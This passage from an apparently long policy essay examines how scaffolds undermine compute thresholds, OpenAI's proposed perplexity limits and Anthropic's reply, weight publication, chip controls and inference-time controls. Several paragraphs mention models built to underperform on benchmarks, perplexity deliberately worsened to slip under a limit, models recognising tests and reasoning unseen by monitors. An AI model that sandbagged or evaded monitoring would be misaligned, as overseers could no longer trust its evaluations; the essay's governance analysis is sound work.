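The EU threshold would drop from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. But the adjustment should count only improvements that the old threshold did not already allow for. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should set a threshold by looking at finished systems such as ChatGPT, rather than models fresh from pre-training. They also suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for later improvements. If the original threshold already allowed for a fivefold gain, and scaffolds now give a tenfold gain, the threshold would only need to be halved, to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cover the 27-billion-parameter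 example but none of the other models in the table.

Cutting the threshold tenfold would cover four of the six models in the table, including Qwen3-8B, which runs on a laptop. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $700,000, so the rule would begin to apply to small companies and well-funded university groups. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold in this range as very cautious and the most likely to cover models that turn out to be harmless.

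Many of the added models would be harmless because a scaffold's value depends on the task. A model built mainly for translation might gain nothing from tools, and a model that cannot make reliable tool calls might gain nothing from a scaffold in a cyberattack. Showing that each model is harmless would still take a thorough evaluation with several scaffolds and large token budgets. Regulators already expect more work at the existing threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

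The lower threshold would also miss some of the models it was meant to cover. It would still exempt gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, although some of the best evidence of a scaffolding gain on a security task comes from that model. A threshold low enough to include it would soon need lowering again. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²³ in a little over four years. Because 10²³ FLOP is also the criterion for a general-purpose model, a threshold lowered to match would put every general-purpose model in the category meant for the riskiest ones.

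The executive order's lower compute threshold for biological models had some of the same problems. Hooker notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

More efficient training further complicates the choice of threshold. It reduces the compute needed for dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it also lets more small organisations reach any given ability, so a lower threshold burdens more of them. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators may have good reasons to move a threshold in either direction and should review it often.

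### Counting inference as well

One obvious fix is for compute thresholds to count the computation used to run a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because inference can substitute for training.

Adding inference compute to training compute would barely change the total. A complete GVS5H run over 100 problems would add less than a millionth to the example model's training compute, even though the scaffold raised the model's score considerably. To account for that gain, a regulator would have to give inference compute much more weight, and the right weight depends on the task and the scaffold.

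Ord raises a more basic objection in the February essay. A training threshold identifies a potentially dangerous model, but a threshold that includes inference depends on how someone uses the model. The same weights could be above the threshold for a customer with a large budget and below it for everyone else. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. That would probably cover the 27-billion-parameter example, which has a built-in reasoning mode. But many recent models are trained to reason, so this might end up close to lowering the threshold for all models.

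### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they should serve only as a first filter before testing. Heim and Koessler take this view and argue that Hooker overlooks this limited role. They add that training compute is hard to manipulate, while a developer can choose favourable benchmarks or build a model that underperforms on them.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without some filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which large companies could afford more easily than startups. A filter might miss a few dangerous models, but testing every model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The essay favours setting the threshold just above the most capable models already known to be safe and raising it after each new generation passes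 its tests.

This works well for detecting when a dangerous ability first appears, since that will probably happen in one of the largest models. The essay deliberately leaves open what to do later, when the ability spreads to smaller ones. Scaffolds weaken the thresholds most at that later stage, because they shorten the time before a small model can do what a large one did first. If a small model would otherwise take a year to catch up, a scaffold published six months after the large model's release could halve that time.

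A filter can still provide a warning. Once a large model can find a new kind of flaw or complete a new kind of attack, regulators know what to look for in smaller models and can test them with the scaffolds people use. The warning comes early only if evaluators gave the large model a good scaffold and enough tokens. Regulators also need the power to act on what they find in a model below the threshold. The EU has this power under Annex XIII, but on Ord's reading, California does not have it under SB 53.

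## Other rules that assume capability follows model size

Compute thresholds rely most explicitly on the idea that larger training runs produce more capable models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) found the same idea behind most of the AI laws that the US, the EU, Britain and China were then preparing or revising. The idea also affects how developers decide whether to publish weights, how governments control chips, and who is responsible when a model causes harm. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit based on a measurement taken before reinforcement learning, and so before any scaffolding is added.

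### Publishing weights

A developer decides once whether to publish a model's weights, but people can keep building scaffolds for the model for years. If the developer bases the decision on the model's score without a scaffold, it assumes that nobody will find a much better way to use the model.

A new scaffold for an old model adds danger only until another freely available model can do the same thing without it. That may not take long, since Puri found that the model size needed for a given average score fell about tenfold in a year. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much scaffolds might improve over the next year or two, not over the whole life of the weights. But this argument is less reassuring if every developer relies on it. Each can say that a rival will soon publish something better, and dangerous abilities then spread even though no single release seems to matter much.

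Ord's point that heavy inference makes weights less valuable offers some further reassurance. In the essay for Forethought, Ord concludes that open-weight models could become less useful but also less dangerous. But in the later version, he expects their importance to fall only "somewhat".

The cautious version fits the GVS5H results better. Inside that scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 186,000 tokens per problem. At 40 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a compressed copy on a good graphics card, one machine would take about 78 minutes per problem, or 18 problems a day. That is far too slow for a public service but fast enough for someone with a few hard problems.

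A developer could reduce the uncertainty by offering a model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights. Outside programmers would build scaffolds for it, and the developer could test the best ones while it could still restrict access. During those months, however, researchers could not study the weights and companies could not run the model privately. The delay would also achieve little if an equally capable open model were already available.

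### Stolen weights and restricted chips

Ord applies a similar argument to the theft of model weights. If training compute stays near GPT-4's level while inference per task grows a hundredfold, stealing the weights saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a $10 million training run would cost about $600,000 two years later. A thief who wanted to serve many users would still have to pay for all the inference, which would be most of the total cost.

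This probably underestimates what the weights are worth, because it counts only the final training run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that is less than $70 million. But Anthropic also uses large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Someone who steals the weights benefits from that work without paying for it, so even a model that is cheap to train can be well worth stealing.

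Chip controls face a different issue, because heavy inference makes running a model a bottleneck as well as training it. One problem in GVS5H takes about 10¹⁶ operations. If 300 million people each submitted one such problem a day, the service would use about 3 × 10²⁴ operations daily. Two days of use would take about as much computation as training the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the service would need nearly 90,000 chips, compared with about 35,000 if it answered each problem with a single call to the same model.

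A country that can't get enough chips may therefore be able to train or download a model but not offer it widely in a heavy scaffold. Ord makes the same point about how many copies of a model can run at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

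A US rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It covers access to computing power, so it can restrict running models as well as training them. It probably matters most for companies that want to serve many customers or run thousands of agents at once.

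Such a rule is hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), written before the rule, observes that export controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use the chips, detect resale through other countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. Cloud companies can check customers' identities, but a customer can split the work among several providers. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide what they are doing.

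Inference is even easier to split up than training, which works best in one data centre. Many calls to a model can run in different places, and someone using a small model at home needs no data centre.

### Who is responsible for a scaffold

Several parties can contribute to one system. Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B, Persis Capital published GVS5H, memdoor's developers rebuilt the scaffold in their own software, and anyone can now run the combination. If the system causes harm, each party can point to something another party did.

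The EU AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds the components needed to use it, such as an interface. Alibaba's duties as a model provider concern the model. A company that sells a scaffolded version is the provider of a system, and has substantial duties if the system is intended for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Most high-risk uses involve decisions about people or the safety of products and infrastructure, so a general programming agent would usually not count as high-risk, even if it could also attack networks.

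Someone who only publishes a scaffold has even fewer duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, companies that supply components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the system's provider the necessary information and help. The article exempts people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The Act's duties for users also don't apply to individuals who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

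Ansari's taxonomy of inference-time controls cites a similar criticism by Kontosis, who finds that the Act puts duties on model developers but largely leaves open who is accountable for harm after deployment. It also cites Williams and colleagues, who think regulators should start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating companies that adapt models. That order makes sense for small firms that add an interface, but less sense for a company whose scaffold adds a dangerous ability, because the original developer may know nothing about the scaffold.

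It would be better to divide responsibility according to what each party can do. The model's developer can test it with good scaffolds before release and publish the results. A company that sells a scaffolded system can test the finished product, watch for misuse and change the software. The author of a free scaffold can test it before publication but has no control over copies. A duty to test would therefore fit commercial sellers best, perhaps with an exemption for scaffolds that improve performance on dangerous tasks only slightly.

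### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, researchers record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then calculate

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69. A lower value means better prediction. It is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws.

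On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using perplexity to set shared safety standards. Pachocki sees better text prediction as the main source of new abilities. In the post, which is quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model was already at 0.732.

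Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI models. For example, a limit might stay in place until researchers have a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

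Perplexity has some advantages over training compute. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, perplexity falls even though compute does not rise. Perplexity also keeps changing after models score almost perfectly on older benchmarks, and developers can measure it before later stages of training begin.

#### What perplexity leaves out

OpenAI measures perplexity after pre-training, when the model has learned to predict text but has not gone through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that this is a serious drawback in a limit. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared the perplexity of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives these figures:

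| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost identical losses but capability scores that rose from 130 to 140.5.

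In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would miss. Ivanov analyzed 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most (95% interval 35% to 75% of the current speed). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models or to a world with a limit, where developers would work harder on everything the limit does not cover.

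The GVS5H scaffold greatly raised Qwen3.8-27B's score without changing its perplexity, so the model would fall on the same side of a perplexity limit with or without the scaffold. This matters less for slowing the leading developers, which is the aim OpenAI proposes, than for deciding which open models are safe.

#### Comparing and manipulating the scores

Developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for each. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Ivanov corrected for this, but the models also have to predict the same text, and OpenAI's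 published scores come from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different training data and methods also make scores hard to compare.

A developer could also make a model's perplexity worse than its capability would suggest. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. More realistic methods include changing the last part of pre-training or adding other training objectives. Kaplan argues that customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a worse score costs the developer almost nothing. To lower the model's score on a broad set of benchmarks, the developer would have to make the product worse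 or misreport the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching that.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Four models are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. Kaplan also concedes that better pre-training may let models do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor.

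Anthropic would keep perplexity as an early warning and combine it with capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. This combination would cover reinforcement learning, and it could cover scaffolds if the evaluators used good ones. Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. It would do almost nothing about small open models, because they are far from any limit that would matter to OpenAI or Anthropic.

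### Alternatives to measuring the model's size

Rules can instead depend on what a model can do, who developed it, how people use it or what harm occurs.

| Approach | What triggers it | Who can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A high score on dangerous tasks | Evaluators with access to the model, or anyone if the weights are open | Someone later builds a better scaffold |
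| Developer revenue or research spending | The size of the company | Auditors and regulators | Small firms and independent scaffold builders are exempt |
| Duties on deployed systems | Selling or using a system for a listed purpose | Regulators and business customers | The use is not on the list, or nobody sells the system |
| Monitoring of large inference workloads | Heavy or suspicious use of hosted computing power | Cloud companies and model hosts | Dangerous work uses little compute or looks ordinary |
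| Incident reporting | A serious failure or harmful event | Companies, their staff and victims | The report comes too late, or nobody connects the harm to the model |
| Strengthening likely targets | A known weakness, whatever model might exploit it | Owners of the targets and security testers | Repairs are slow, or the weakness is hard to repair |

Testing a model's capabilities is the most direct approach, but the tests are expensive and can miss what a later scaffold adds. Company size is much easier to check. New York's RAISE Act will apply to large frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers. A revenue threshold alone would miss a well-funded company with no product yet, which is a reason to count research spending too.

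Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for company-based rules. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. But a company that spends billions on AI research would still be easy to identify, and a company-based rule could require it to test all its models, regardless of which was largest.

The weakness is that almost anyone can write a scaffold. Alibaba would meet any likely revenue test, but a few programmers who publish a scaffold would not. Including them would mean regulating a lot of ordinary software, since most scaffolds are harmless and many take only a few days to write.

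Incident reports can reveal scaffolds that no evaluator thought of. The RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days. These rules work best when the developer hosts the model and can see what happened. When the weights are open, the developer may learn of an attack from the news, and investigators may never find out which model the attacker used.

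### Controls on running models

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy lists 20 ways to govern running models. Six monitor use, for example by counting each customer's tokens or linking requests to an account. Seven verify that such records are true, for example by running the model in sealed hardware that certifies which program it ran. The other seven restrict use, for example by limiting requests, filtering answers, limiting what an agent may do or providing a way to stop a running system.

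At least one major provider already offers the underlying technology for 15 of the 20, according to Ansari's survey of services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer still need years of research, and no provider in the survey measures the energy used by individual requests.

Available technology doesn't guarantee protection. Ansari judged every mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold. Ansari rated the mechanism adequate in 38 of the 154 cases where one applied, about a quarter, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater checked only seven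 of the readiness ratings and agreed with five.

Counting tokens would identify some heavy scaffolds, but it would not show which ones are dangerous. A thousand problems in GVS5H would take about 186 million tokens. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack can take 100 million, but a busy programming team could use as many, so a limit low enough to catch the attack would also catch ordinary work.

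The content of requests is more informative, but reading it intrudes more on users' privacy and requires the host to keep records. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, so they may be gone if an investigation starts two months after an attack. A company that rents out only the chips can see power use and the number of hours, but usually not the customer's prompts.

### A scaffolded 27-billion-parameter model under each rule

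Suppose a 27-billion-parameter open model running in a published scaffold can match a large model without a scaffold on a dangerous task. The approaches treat that small model very differently depending on who runs it.

| Approach | A company hosts the scaffolded model | A private user runs it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Probably no effect, because the scaffold does not change perplexity | No effect |
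| Capability tests | Evaluators can test the finished system and require safeguards | Tests can affect the decision to publish, but not copies people already have |
| Revenue or research spending | Covers a large developer or host, but not a small scaffold builder | No duties for the user |
| Duties on deployed systems | Apply if the system has a listed use | Usually none for personal use |
| Inference monitoring | The host can count tokens, check requests and close accounts | Nobody else can see the calls |
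| Incident reporting | The host can report misuse it detects | A report depends on a victim or investigator |
| Strengthening targets | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm equally |

Once a private user has downloaded the weights and the scaffold, rules aimed at developers or hosts cannot stop them from running the model. Ansari describes this use as a gap in the taxonomy's coverage. He finds that fine-tuning defeats controls built into the model, while external controls can survive on a hosted platform, which someone running the model at home does not use. Chip controls are also unlikely to help, because the model runs on hardware that people buy for games and ordinary work.

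Governments could make it illegal to possess certain weights, but enforcing that would mean inspecting private computers, and copies would remain in other countries. Laws against fraud, hacking and weapons still apply to what people do with a model. These laws can deter people who expect the police to identify them, but they do less against an anonymous attacker abroad.

That leaves the decision to publish and the protection of targets. To protect targets, defenders can use the same cheap models as attackers. A software maintainer, for example, can run a scaffold like Fort's nano-analyzer before every release. Checking and repairing the flaws may be harder than finding them, because most of the flaws Mythos Preview reported were still waiting for outside review. Other targets need different protections, such as a bank delaying unusual payments or a company that makes DNA to order checking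 its customers and their orders. These measures work whether the attacker used a small model, a large one or none.
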